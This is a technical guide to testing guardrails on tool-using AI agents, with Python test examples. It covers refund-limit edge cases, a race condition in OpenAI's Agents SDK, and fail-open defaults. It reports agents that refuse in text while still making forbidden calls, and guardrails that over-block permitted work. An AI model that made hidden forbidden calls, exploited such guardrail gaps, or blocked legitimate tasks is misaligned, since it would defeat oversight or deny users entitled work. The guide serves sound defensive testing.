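# Testing guardrails for AI agents: passing and failing cases, retry budgets and regression checks in CI

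## What a guardrail on an agent does and what a test can observe

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools and read their results in a loop. A tool is a function, such as one that sends an email or refunds a card payment. The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop and carries out the tool calls. A guardrail is a check outside the agent's model that returns a verdict on an input, a tool call or an output: allow it, block it, or ask a human. Some guardrails are a few lines of code that compare a number with a limit, while others use a second model to classify text.

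Developers do little testing of guardrails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that only about 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects target security, performance, resilience, privacy, policy compliance and similar concerns, the category that includes guardrails. Testing is difficult partly because a model may reply differently to the same input, so a test can pass in one run and fail in the next with no change to the code. A guardrail written in code does not have this problem, and much of the skill in testing one is in keeping the live model out of the test.

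A support agent for an online shop might have two tools, `refund` and `send_email`. Under the shop's policy, refunds up to $100 go through. Refunds above $100 and up to $500 need a person's approval, and the guardrail blocks anything larger. The agent may email only the customer on the ticket.

### The loop, and where a check can sit in it

A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The harness puts this message into a prompt, together with its standing instructions, the definitions of the two tools and any earlier conversation, and sends the prompt to the model. The model's reply contains a request for a tool call, which is only structured text containing the name `refund`, a ticket number and the amount 40. No money moves until the harness dispatches the request, meaning that it runs the real refund function with those arguments. The harness appends the function's result to the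 conversation and sends the longer conversation to the model, which replies again. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call. The harness passes that reply to the customer as the final answer.

Anthropic documents this cycle for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on its Claude models. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes nearly the same cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In both, the model requests a tool call and the harness then executes it. Guardrails on tool calls depend on the gap between the request and its execution.

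Microsoft's documentation for its agent platform Foundry lists four points at which a guardrail can intervene: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. In the support agent, a check on the input runs before the model receives the customer's message and can reject a request unrelated to the shop, but it can't check the amount in a later tool call. A check before the tool runs can inspect the actual arguments, such as `amount=900` or an unfamiliar email address, and is the last one that can stop the call from taking effect. By the time a check on the tool's response runs, the money has been paid out, but the check can still inspect the result and keep, for example, another customer's address out of the model's next prompt. The check on the final output covers only the text that the customer will read.

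Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for agent policies, has eight interception points. It adds to the four positions the start and end of the agent's run and the moments before and after each model call. The four positions are enough for most testing, provided that somebody confirms which are in use. In Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on its underlying model, so if the agent's guardrail has no control for a given risk on tool calls, nothing scans tool calls for that risk.

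OpenAI's agent kit has similar gaps. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. It recommends putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. But OpenAI's *Guardrails* states that tool guardrails cover function tools the developer defines, not hosted tools or the built-in shell tool. Input guardrails also run in parallel with the model by default, so a tool may run before the guardrail returns a verdict.

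Whoever writes a test has to know what the harness does after a block. In Anthropic's kit, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and it typically then tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A blocked $900 refund may therefore come back as a request for $500, or as the same request again. OpenAI's tool guardrails can either reject the call with a message and let the loop continue, or throw an error that halts the run.

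### Three things that resemble a guardrail

A model may refuse a request because of its training, but a new model version or a differently worded ticket can change that. Instructions in the prompt ("never refund more than $500") have the same weakness. Microsoft describes them as useful but not enforceable, since they sit in the same stream of text as user input and tool results. A refusal by the model and a block by a guardrail can look the same from outside, because no refund happens in either case. Anthropic's kit lets a developer tell them apart. A run in which the model declined ends with the stop reason `refusal`, whereas a guardrail's rejection appears in the conversation as the result of a tool call the model requested.

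Access rights determine which credential may use which service, usually regardless of what has happened in the conversation. Microsoft gives the example of a token for the chat service Slack, which is harmless for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Similarly, the support agent's mail credential allows it to send mail to any address. The mail server can't check whether an address belongs to the customer on the ticket because it has no access to the ticket.

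A sandbox restricts the files and network connections that a running program can access. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool Codex provides, so tools from outside servers must enforce their own guardrails. A sandbox would also do little to stop a $900 refund, because the refund is a well-formed request to a payment service that the agent is supposed to reach. Sandboxes and narrow credentials are still useful because they limit the damage when a guardrail fails, but a test of the guardrail should not pass merely because a sandbox or narrow credential blocked the action.

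### A scripted model and a spy tool

A test can observe the verdict, the calls that reach the tool, the messages returned to the model, the final answer, and whatever the harness records. The verdict is the easiest to observe. In a worked example from Microsoft's specification, an email agent must not write to outside recipients. The test gives the policy a proposed call with an outside address and asserts that the decision equals `deny`. This checks only the rule, because the harness could ignore the verdict or request it too late and the assertion would still pass.

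The final answer is the least reliable of the five, because it can contradict what the agent did. A support agent can say that it is unable to issue a refund when it has just issued one. Codex ends every turn with a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", but Bolin points out that its main output is often the change it made on the machine. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly distinguishes the transcript, where an agent may write that it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database.

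So the test should observe the tool, and it needs a model that is certain to make the forbidden request. A scripted model has the same interface as the real one but returns replies that the tester wrote in advance. A spy tool has the same name and parameters as the real tool, records every call it receives and has no outside effect. Programmers call these stand-ins test doubles. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) lists five kinds (dummy, stub, spy, mock and fake) and gives the usual reasons for using them, which are to make tests fast, isolated and deterministic.

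In Python, with invented names for the helper classes, the $900 case looks like this:

```python
def test_900_dollar_refund_never_reaches_the_tool():
    model = ScriptedModel([
        tool_call("refund", ticket="T-17", amount=900),
        final_text("I could not issue that refund."),
    ])
    refund = SpyTool("refund")
    agent = build_agent(model=model, tools=[refund])
    agent.run("Please refund my order.")
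    assert model.replies_left == 0
    assert refund.calls == []
```

The last line makes the main check, that the spy recorded nothing. The spy would also have recorded nothing if the run had crashed before the model's first reply, so the line before it checks that the script was fully used. The harness fetches the second reply only after it has dealt with the first, so a fully used script shows that the $900 request was made and handled. If the harness halted on a block instead, the script would contain only the first reply and the test would expect the error.

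`build_agent` has to be the function that assembles the agent in production. The test replaces only the two ends and runs the real guardrail and dispatch code between them. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* that a test which replaces every interacting component gives no real insight into how the components work together. Their framework, developed at BMW and Amazon Web Services, can mix scripted and live model replies. In one test of a driver-assistance agent, scripted replies carry the conversation until the customer asks for winter tyres. A live model then takes over, and the test checks that the agent called the booking tool with the right appointment.

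Existing libraries supply most of the parts. Pydantic's *Unit testing*, the guide for the Pydantic AI framework, describes a `FunctionModel`, which replaces the model with a function the tester writes. The function receives the conversation so far and returns a tool call or text. A separate setting blocks real model requests for the whole test file, so a test can't accidentally call a live model if the tester forgets to replace it. The guide also shows why the tester should choose the tool arguments. The simpler `TestModel` calls every tool with arguments it generates. In the guide's weather example, it generates a date in the past, so the code for future forecasts never runs. A refund test that used `TestModel` might similarly never try an amount above $500.

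### Exact tests and trials

The $900 test gives the same result every time, so one failure is enough to show a fault. A pass shows that the harness does not carry out this refund if the model requests it. The test does not measure how often a real model would make the request, or whether the agent handles an ordinary complaint well. To measure those, a team runs the whole agent with a live model many times. Anthropic calls each attempt a trial, and the result is a rate, such as 46 of 50 trials in which the agent resolved the ticket correctly.

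Trials with a real model are weak evidence that a guardrail works. If fifty conversations produce no refund above $500, the guardrail may have blocked every attempt, or the model may never have made one. Trials are still necessary because a scripted model gives preset responses, so it can't reveal that a tool description is confusing or that a rejection message makes the real model keep retrying without progress.

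Trials can also use stand-in tools that are more elaborate than a spy. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) uses a language model to simulate the backend. The model follows the real tool's format, answers from an invented customer account, returns errors the agent can recover from, and takes no outside action. This keeps a long conversation plausible, but it adds a second component whose replies can vary.

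Kohl and colleagues arrange the two kinds of test in layers, with single components at the bottom, then interactions with a scripted model, then the complete agent. Each layer runs only if the one below has passed. This order seems right for guardrails, because a broken dispatch path makes the expensive trials of the complete agent hard to interpret. Kohl and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the wider benefits is qualitative. When the guardrail is itself a model, its verdicts can vary, so its accuracy is a rate too, but the tester can also script its verdict and check exactly whether the harness enforces a "block".

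### Five properties, and two ways of failing

Tests of an agent's guardrails have five properties to establish:

- No forbidden effect: a call that the policy forbids never reaches the tool.
- No spread of blocked content: text that a guardrail has stopped does not turn up in a later prompt, tool call or answer.
- Retries that end: after a block or an error, the agent stops trying within a declared limit.
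- Pauses that hold: a call that needs approval does not run until a person has approved it.
- True records: the stored account of each decision agrees with what happened.

Most of these state that something bad never happens, but "retries that end" seems to state that something good eventually happens. Computer scientists call the first kind safety properties and the second liveness properties, using "safety" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the formal definition of liveness, alongside one of safety. In the paper, an execution is an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that has stopped repeats its last state, and a property P is the set of executions it permits. P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning with no continuation in P. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has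 at least one continuation in P.

The $900 refund fits the first definition. Once the spy has recorded the call, nothing later in the run can undo the violation, and the tester can point to the step where it occurred. A finite test can therefore refute a safety property, but it can't refute a liveness property, because an agent that has requested the same refund forty times might still give up before the next request, and the same is true after any number of requests.

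Adding a bound replaces the liveness property "the agent eventually stops" with a safety property such as "the agent makes at most three attempts". A fourth attempt is then an identifiable violation that a test spy can record. In Anthropic's kit, the loop runs until the model finishes on its own unless a limit is set. If it reaches a set maximum number of turns, it ends with a distinct error that a test can check for.

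Alpern and Schneider note that the two kinds of property also call for different proofs. Proving safety requires an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, such as that no refund has run without a verdict permitting it. Proving liveness requires a quantity that decreases but cannot do so forever, such as the number of remaining attempts.

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) applies the distinction between safety and liveness to systems of several agents. One of its safety properties is that a financial agent makes no investment before another agent has calculated the risk. An example of a liveness property is that every user request eventually gets a response.

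Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For the approval pause, the safety requirement is that a $300 refund must not run before a person approves it. The liveness requirement is that the refund must eventually run after approval, which for a test means within a stated time. The liveness requirement is easy to leave out, but without it, a guardrail that blocks everything would pass, as would a harness with the refund tool's name misspelled. Both satisfy "no forbidden effect" and would pass the $900 test above, but they would fail if the tester changed the amount to $40 and required the spy to have recorded exactly one call.

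## Passing cases and failing cases

A test case for a guardrail has four parts: an input, a starting state, an expected verdict and an expected effect. In the $900 test, the input is a request for a $900 refund on ticket T-17. The starting state, implicit in the code, is a ticket with no earlier refunds. The expected verdict is a block, and the expected effect is that the spy records no call.

Writing all four down often exposes gaps in the policy before any code runs. Anthropic suggests asking whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a task. If two people at the shop disagree about a refund in another currency, the shop needs to settle the policy before anyone writes the test.

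### Why each failing case needs a twin

A test suite needs both passing cases, which the guardrail should allow, and failing cases, which it should block. A guardrail that blocks everything gets every failing case right, and a harness with no guardrail gets every passing case right. Pairs of cases that differ in only one respect are the most informative. For example, the failing case might be an email with an attachment to a stranger, and the passing case the same email and attachment to the customer on the ticket. This pair exposes a faulty guardrail that blocks all attachments, because it wrongly blocks the email to the customer. If the passing case were a plain email to the customer, the same guardrail would get both cases right.

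Anthropic faced the same problem when it tested whether its Claude app searched the web at the right times. Testing only questions that call for a search can produce an agent that searches for almost everything, so the team added questions that the model should answer from what it already knows.

Researchers who build data for guardrails construct closely matched safe and unsafe cases. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) generate a run that contains one unsafe step, keep everything before that step fixed, and regenerate the rest in two safe versions, one where the agent declines the risky action and one where it finishes the task another way. They add a harmless run with the same tools so that a guardrail trained on the data does not treat a tool's name as a sign of danger. The policy tests in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) follow the same principle. For example, a transfer tool may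 be on the permitted list while the proposed amount exceeds the limit. The 316 task pairs in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) are less closely matched, each with one benign and one harmful request.

### The refund table

The most useful pairs of test cases for the shop's refund rule differ by one cent. The table is based on three assumptions: the refund tool also takes a currency, the limits apply to the total refunded on a ticket, and each row starts from a ticket with no earlier refunds.

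| Proposed refund | Expected verdict | Calls the spy records | A fault this case reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | allow | one | `<` in place of `<=` at the lower limit |
| $100.01 | ask a human | none before approval | rounding to whole dollars |
| $500.00 | ask a human | none before approval | `<` in place of `<=` at the upper limit |
| $500.01 | block | none | rounding, or no upper limit at all |
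| −$40.00 | block | none | a check for large amounts only |
| no amount | block | none | a missing amount that counts as zero |
| 100.00 British pounds | block | none | a comparison that ignores the currency |
| `"1000"`, as text | block | none | a comparison of text with text |
| $100.00, five times | allow once, then ask a human | one before approval | no memory of earlier refunds |

Someone has to decide what the policy means for the rows listed after $500.01. A negative refund satisfies `amount <= 100`, and with some payment services it might charge the customer. A missing amount is risky if the guardrail treats it as zero while the payment service treats it as a request for a full refund. The rule-based guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) block a call that lacks a required argument and return a message naming the argument so the agent can correct the call. They alert a human if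 the agent uses up its retries.

A $100 refund limit that ignores currency allows 100 pounds, which is worth more than $100, and blocks 10,000 yen, which is worth less. For a shop that sells only in dollars, the simplest policy is to block refunds in any other currency. A shop that sells abroad would convert the amount to dollars first, and would then need a yen refund worth less than $100 as a passing case.

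The amount may arrive as text because a model writes its tool calls as text and can put quotation marks around a number. Python raises an error when code compares text with a number, so the result depends on whether the guardrail fails open or closed. If both sides are text, Python compares them character by character. "1000" then sorts before "500" because 1 comes before 5, so a $1,000 refund passes a $500 limit. The team can reject all text amounts or convert them to numbers. If it converts them, the tool must receive the same value that the guardrail checked.

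### Five refunds of $100

The rule `amount <= 100` allows each of the five identical calls in the last row, so the customer receives $500 without the approval that a single $500 refund would have needed. This is correct if the limit applies to each refund separately, but a rule that receives only the current call can't enforce a limit on the whole ticket.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, prove this in general. If the same call follows two different histories, and the policy permits it after only one of them, a guardrail that receives the call alone must return the same verdict both times and so errs at least once. They also calculate the cost of leaving out the history. Let *A* be the call, *H* the history, and *p* the probability, given both, that the call complies with the policy. A guardrail that receives only *A* gives the call a compliance score between 0 and 1. Its smallest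 possible average squared error is

E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + E[Var(*p* | *A*)]

The left-hand term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, and the right-hand term is the error added by ignoring it. For the five refunds without approval, the left-hand term is zero because the history fully determines *p*, which is 1 for the opening refund and 0 for the other four. The average of *p* is 0.2 and its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Without the history, the best available score is 0.2 for every call, which does not help decide which refund to allow. Replacing the rule with a more capable model does not help if the model receives the same input. Kang and colleagues count 29 of the 43 requirements in an airline's policy as depending on the conversation or on earlier tool results.

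So the guardrail needs a running total for each ticket. Yang (2026) observes in *AgentTrust* that most production guardrails check each call separately, and adds a tracker that looks for dangerous sequences of individually harmless steps. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for rules with memory, a task can have a quota of calls, and a call counts against the quota even if the tool then fails. Counting failed calls is the cautious choice for refunds, because a payment that timed out may still have gone through. However, if the refund really did fail, a person will have to approve the next attempt.

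To test a running total, the team should add pairs of cases that make the same call from different starting states. A $100 refund must go through on a ticket with no earlier refunds, but must wait for approval on a ticket with $100 already refunded. Five $100 refunds on five different tickets must all go through, which checks that the code resets the total for each ticket. The team should also close and reopen the conversation between two refunds on one ticket, in case the total is stored only in the conversation's memory.

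### When the model declines by itself

Suppose a tester writes the $900 test with a live model. The customer asks for $900, the model follows its instructions and declines, the spy records nothing, and the test succeeds. If somebody then deletes the guardrail by accident, the test still succeeds because the model still declines. Months later, a new model version or an unusually persuasive complaint leads the model to request $900, and the shop pays it.

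A test that expects a refusal is likely to pass even without a guardrail, because current models decline most forbidden requests without help. Kang and colleagues ran agents on 24 airline tasks in which the correct response was to refuse, with four tries at each. With no guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all four tries on 23 of the 24 tasks, and GPT 5.4 on 18. Adding a guardrail made of generated Python rules brought Sonnet to 24. A results table could accurately report a perfect score with the guardrail on, but the guardrail accounts for at most one of those 24 successes. Over those 96 runs, it checked only three calls and blocked two of them.

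But on 26 passing cases, where the task required the agent to make a permitted change, the same guardrail cut Sonnet's consistent successes from 13 to 5.

Similarly, *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports that agents with no guardrail executed an unsafe call in 10.6% of 1,600 runs. A test that failed only when an agent executed an unsafe call would have passed in about nine out of ten of these runs, even though there was no guardrail.

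Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured what share of refusals in chat systems came from a guardrail in front of the model rather than from the model itself. The share was 0%, between 41% and 45%, or 99% in three settings that differed only in what the guardrail had to read and would look the same in an ordinary results table. They attributed a refusal to the guardrail only if it exactly matched the guardrail's fixed block message, since a looser match would have included some of the model's own refusals. A live test of an agent can make the same distinction if the guardrail's rejection has a fixed code or wording.

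A test needs to check the agent's tool calls because a model can refuse in its text and still make the forbidden call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models and found 219 such cases, all under prompts that stressed safety.

A scripted model removes the ambiguity, because its first reply is the $900 request whatever the customer writes. The outcome of the test then depends on the guardrail:

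| Model in the $900 test | Guardrail in place | Guardrail deleted |
|---|---|---|
| live model that declines | test succeeds | test succeeds |
| scripted model that requests $900 | test succeeds | test fails |

A team still needs live trials to measure how often a model requests something forbidden. Cartagena and Teixeira ran such trials with an "observe" mode, in which the guardrail records a verdict on each call but never intervenes. The models they tested attempted forbidden calls about as often with blocking on as without it, so a team should not expect a guardrail to deter attempts.

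Live trials can also compare rejection messages. In the airline tests, the Python rules returned a fixed error message and the agents tended to retry blindly. When a guardrail named the missing step, such as asking the customer to confirm, the agent usually corrected its call in one turn.

A live model may find a route that no tester thought of. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test failed the run, although the customer got a better result. When a live refund agent finds such a route, the tester can decide whether the policy permits it and turn the route into a scripted case.

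Runs without a guardrail are also a good source of passing cases. *NOMOS* (2026) checks which tool calls a set of rules would have blocked in runs where an unguarded agent completed its task. The worst airline rule, which required confirmation before a booking, would have blocked five out of six bookings. A person still has to review these calls, because a successful run can contain a call that the policy forbids.

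### Guardrails that classify by judgement

An amount limit is a comparison, but a rule such as "do not promise compensation that the shop has not agreed to" requires a judgement about text. A guardrail for that rule will make mistakes, and each call has one of four outcomes:

| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail allows |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden call | correct block | miss |
| Permitted call | false block | correct pass |

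The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of forbidden calls, so measuring it requires failing cases. The false-block rate is the number of false blocks divided by the number of permitted calls, so measuring it requires passing cases.

Guardrails that search for fixed patterns also make both errors. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that extracts the text from a tool call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns and then applies the policy. The firewall blocked all 48 attack instances in the test set, although with so few, the true miss rate could still be a few per cent. It also blocked 6 of 500 benign calls, a false-block rate of 1.2%. All six were database queries with an "or" condition, which resembled one of the patterns. Each of these queries would make a good passing case for the next version.

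Tests that use a fixed list of known attacks overstate protection against attackers who adapt. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their firewall may miss new variants of known attacks. Yang reports that a set of rules reached 96.7% accuracy on 630 scenarios after being patched, and does not present this result as a fresh test.

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces TS-Bench, a larger test of guardrails that judge one step at a time. Each item contains the user's request, the history so far, the available tools and a proposed call, with a label of safe, controversial or unsafe. The part drawn from AgentDojo, an earlier test environment, has 868 safe steps and 352 unsafe ones. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, caught every unsafe step in this part, but its accuracy was only 55.7%, so it must have blocked about 540 of the safe steps, or 62%. A guardrail that allowed every step would have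 scored 71%, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a guardrail misses unsafe steps or blocks safe ones.

Newer models do much better. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *ToolRosetta*, ran current guardrails on the AgentDojo and AgentHarm parts of TS-Bench. The threat comes from instructions hidden in data the agent reads in AgentDojo, and from the user's own request in AgentHarm. Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard on their paired runs, and TS-Guard is Mou and colleagues' model.

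| Guardrail | AgentDojo part: unsafe steps caught | AgentDojo part: safe steps blocked | AgentHarm part: unsafe steps caught | AgentHarm part: safe steps blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 1% | 83% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 8% | 89% | 28% |
| StepGuard | 99% | 4% | 83% | 32% |
| TS-Guard | 88% | 8% | 98% | 48% |

The gap between the two parts shows that a published rate may not hold for a different kind of traffic. Even the way an agent writes a call can matter. Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote each call as a shell command with the same tool and arguments. TS-Guard's false-block rate on the AgentDojo part rose from 7.8% to 29%, while Gemini's verdicts there did not change. Three other specialised guardrails shifted even more than TS-Guard, and StepGuard barely changed. A forty-line parser that restored the original form removed the effect. This suggests another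 kind of pair for the suite, two calls that do the same thing in different notation and must receive the same verdict.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a false block. *TACT-Bench* (2026) treats a block during a harmless task as an error only if the user had authorised the blocked call. It compares two guardrails on 1,242 harmless runs each. One blocked calls in 2.6% of its runs, but none were false blocks because every blocked call was unauthorised. The other blocked calls in 24.7% of its runs. Many of the blocked calls were authorised and went through later, after the customer confirmed. In 8.1% of the runs, an authorised call never went through, and nearly all of those runs failed. For a refund agent, a short delay for confirmation may be intended, so the suite should record delays and lost refunds separately.

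### How many blocks are correct

When unsafe calls are rare, most blocks can be wrong even if the false-block rate is low. Suppose the shop's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, of which 5 are unsafe, and the guardrail has the rates that Yuan and colleagues measured. It catches all 5 unsafe calls, but it also blocks 1.2% of the other 9,995, which is about 120 calls. Of the roughly 125 calls it blocks each day, only 5 (4%) are unsafe.

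*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. If *p* is the share of calls that are unsafe, *c* the share of unsafe calls that the guardrail catches, and *f* the false-block rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on *p*. *StepShield* (2026) reports a model-based detector that catches 95.4% of unsafe cases with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. In the paper's test set, where 8.1% of cases are unsafe, about 60% of the alarms are correct. At the shop's rate of 5 in 10,000, less than 1% of the detector's alarms would be correct, and it would raise about 560 false alarms a day.

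Whether 120 false blocks a day are acceptable depends on the consequences of each one. If a block delays a customer's refund by an hour, the shop may accept the delays to stop five bad payments. If a person reviews every block, 24 of every 25 reviews will end in approval, and the reviewer may stop reading carefully. The figure of 120 also applies only if the shop's calls resemble the 500 in the published test. An agent that never queries a database would avoid the one pattern that caused all six errors in that test, though it might trigger other errors.

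For half the blocks to be correct, the shop would need a false-block rate of about 0.05%. A set of 500 passing cases is too small to confirm that rate, since it would produce only 0.25 false blocks on average. The team would need several thousand permitted calls, preferably from its own logs. Ordinary code avoids this problem for the amount limits, because a correct comparison never blocks an amount within the limit.

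## Checking that a blocked call never reached the tool

A guardrail has blocked a tool call only if the call never takes effect, whether before the verdict, after it, or after the run has ended. For the $900 refund, the payment service must never receive the request. Three other outcomes can look like a block to the caller even though the refund went through.

| What happens | What the caller gets | Can the refund have gone through? |
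|---|---|---|
| The guardrail blocks the call | a rejection message or an error | no |
| The guardrail raises an error, and the run stops | an error | yes, if the tool started first |
| The harness cancels a running call | an error or a cancellation notice | yes, if the request had already left |
| The model apologises | "I could not issue that refund" | yes, because the text is independent of the call |

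Cancelling a call does not recall a request that the payment service has already received, and it may not stop the tool's own code either. According to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*, the OpenAI Agents SDK has run ordinary Python tool functions on separate worker threads since version 0.8.0. Python can stop waiting for a thread but can't force it to end, so a refund function may finish running after the harness has "cancelled" it.

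The spy tool should record a call on its first line. If it recorded only finished calls, it would miss a call that reached the tool and was then cancelled, and the test would wrongly pass.

The test should also count calls rather than completed tasks. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, agents received written procedures for harmless work, followed by harmful requests. The procedures turned 50 previously safe runs into unsafe ones. In 24 of them, the agent executed a forbidden action but never achieved the harmful goal, so a check of the final outcome would have missed the violation.

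### The race in OpenAI's Agents SDK

The Agents SDK runs input guardrails alongside the agent by default. Suppose a guardrail takes 1.2 seconds to classify the customer's message, and the agent's model takes 0.8 seconds to request a refund. The harness dispatches the refund immediately. The guardrail trips 0.4 seconds later and the run ends with the correct error, but the customer already has the money. This is a race condition, because the result depends on which of two concurrent tasks finishes first.

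In March 2025, when the kit was at version 0.0.7, a contributor named rach raised the problem in a proposed change titled *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*. The example was an agent with file system access and a guardrail against deleting files. A maintainer replied that the behaviour was intended and documented, and that developers who wanted the check to run first could run it in ordinary Python before starting the agent.

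Users kept reporting that tools ran even though a guardrail had tripped. Issue 889 on the project's page described this fault, and another user, adeelmc, reported it in version 0.1.0 in *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*. The guardrail raised the right error, so a test that checked only for the error would have passed, but OpenAI's log of the run showed tools executing afterwards.

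The maintainers declined one fix in October 2025. Another contributor, RVV-karma, proposed a setting called `run_in_parallel` that, when false, makes the guardrail finish before the agent starts. The tests listed with this proposal checked the setting's value, and such a test passes even if no other code reads the setting. A reviewer then found that in streaming mode, where the harness passes on the model's reply piece by piece, the agent's first turn still ran. A test with a spy tool, run in both modes, could have revealed this before the review.

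OpenAI released the change in version 0.6.0. Its documentation now states that in blocking mode, a tripped guardrail prevents the agent from executing at all. Two later fixes apply to parallel mode. Since version 0.8.0, the kit cancels the model's task when a guardrail trips. Since version 0.14.1, it also stops a streamed run from executing more tools once the harness detects that the guardrail has tripped. Neither fix helps if the tool starts before the guardrail returns its verdict.

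Parallel execution is still the documented default. OpenAI's changelog lists no change to it up to version 0.13.0, and a comparison by Arcjet, which sells a rival guardrail, also gives parallel as the default. OpenAI released version 0.26.0 on 24 November 2026, and the leading zero means the kit is still changing quickly, so it is safer to set the mode explicitly, as OpenAI does in its current guide's example.

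The project's test suite now includes a file on the timing of input guardrails in streaming mode. That suite can't show whether an application has left the setting at its default, so the application needs its own test.

Parallel mode can be a reasonable choice because most messages are harmless, and a customer who asks about opening hours gets an answer sooner if the check and the model run together. If none of the agent's tools have side effects, a late verdict wastes only the model call. OpenAI's guide recommends parallel guardrails when speed matters more than avoiding that waste.

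A harness can also run the guardrail and the model at the same time but hold every tool call until the verdict arrives, which keeps most of the speed and avoids the race. DEENUU1 (2026) proposes guardrails for another framework that run before the model by default. An optional parallel mode runs the guardrail alongside the model request and cancels the request if the guardrail trips.

Cancellation is also the usual way to stop a running agent in LangGraph, a framework that represents an agent as a graph of steps. In the LangGraph forum thread *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a user named gui asked how a failed check could stop an agent running in parallel. The reply was to raise an exception in the guardrail's step, which makes LangGraph cancel every step still in progress. This stops later work, but it can't take back a request that a refund tool has already sent.

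### Holding back the verdict

An ordinary test misses this race because a stand-in guardrail returns its verdict immediately and so always finishes first. The test needs to hold back the verdict until the tool has had every chance to run, and then check that the spy is empty. The helper names are again invented:

```python
@pytest.mark.asyncio
@pytest.mark.parametrize("streaming", [False, True])
@pytest.mark.parametrize("verdict, expected", [("block", 0), ("allow", 2)])
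async def test_tools_wait_for_the_verdict(streaming, verdict, expected):
    asked, release = asyncio.Event(), asyncio.Event()

    async def held_guardrail(message):
        asked.set()
        await release.wait()
        return verdict

    refund = SpyTool("refund")
    model = ScriptedModel([
        [tool_call("refund", ticket="T-17", amount=40),
         tool_call("refund", ticket="T-18", amount=40)],
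        final_text("Done."),
    ])
    agent = build_agent(model=model, tools=[refund],
                        input_guardrail=held_guardrail)
    run = asyncio.create_task(
        run_to_end(agent, "Please refund both orders.", streaming))

    await asyncio.wait_for(asked.wait(), timeout=5)
    await asyncio.sleep(0.5)      # time for a call that runs too early
    assert refund.calls == []

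    release.set()
    await run
    await asyncio.sleep(0.5)      # time for a call that runs too late
    assert len(refund.calls) == expected
```

The test starts the agent, waits until the harness has consulted the guardrail, and waits another half second. The scripted model and the spy respond within milliseconds, so a harness that doesn't wait for the verdict will have called the refund tool by then. The test then releases the verdict and lets the run finish. The last two lines check for calls that run after a block, which is the fault adeelmc reported.

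The two `parametrize` lines have two values each, so they produce four tests, one for each verdict in each mode. In the "allow" tests, which are the passing cases, the spy must record both refunds.

The helper `run_to_end` accepts only the error that the harness raises for a block. In streaming mode, it also reads the stream to the end, because some harnesses make progress only while the caller is reading.

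Fixed pauses often make tests unreliable, but this one can cause only false passes. If the spy records a call before the test releases the verdict, the harness is at fault, regardless of the machine's speed. On an overloaded machine, the early call might come after the half-second pause, and the test could miss the race. Running the test once with the guardrail in parallel mode shows whether the pause is long enough, because the test must fail in that mode.

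The same method works for a guardrail directly in front of the tool. The test holds back the verdict on the refund call itself and checks that the spy records no calls until the test releases the verdict.

Two calls in one reply can also interfere with each other. Suppose the model requests two $100 refunds on one ticket, and the policy allows $100 in total without approval. If the harness checks both calls before it runs either, the guardrail reads a running total of zero each time and allows both. To prevent this, the guardrail has to allow the call and add its amount to the total in one atomic step. To test this, the spy pauses the first refund after it starts but before it finishes, and the second refund must then wait for approval.

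A reply may also contain a permitted $40 refund and a forbidden $900 one. If the guardrail rejects only the $900 call, the spy should record exactly the $40 call. If the guardrail halts the whole run, the $40 refund may or may not have gone through by then, and the result can change from one run to the next. The shop could require verdicts on all calls in a reply before the harness runs any of them. The test should cover both orders of the two calls, since a harness that runs calls one after another might pass in one order and fail in the other.

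### When the guardrail itself fails

A guardrail can crash, time out, or return something that isn't a verdict. The harness then either blocks the action (fails closed) or lets it proceed (fails open).

OpenAI also publishes Guardrails, a separate library that adds checks to the software developers use to call its models. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the library by default treats an execution error, such as an invalid model name, as no violation. The guide calls this mode "fail-safe", although it fails open. If a developer misspells the name of the model that does the checking, every check fails, and the library reports each one as `tripwire_triggered=False`, the same value as for a harmless message.

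A strict setting, `raise_guardrail_errors=True`, raises an exception instead. OpenAI has since moved the library's documentation to new sites, so a team should confirm the default in its installed version, preferably with a test.
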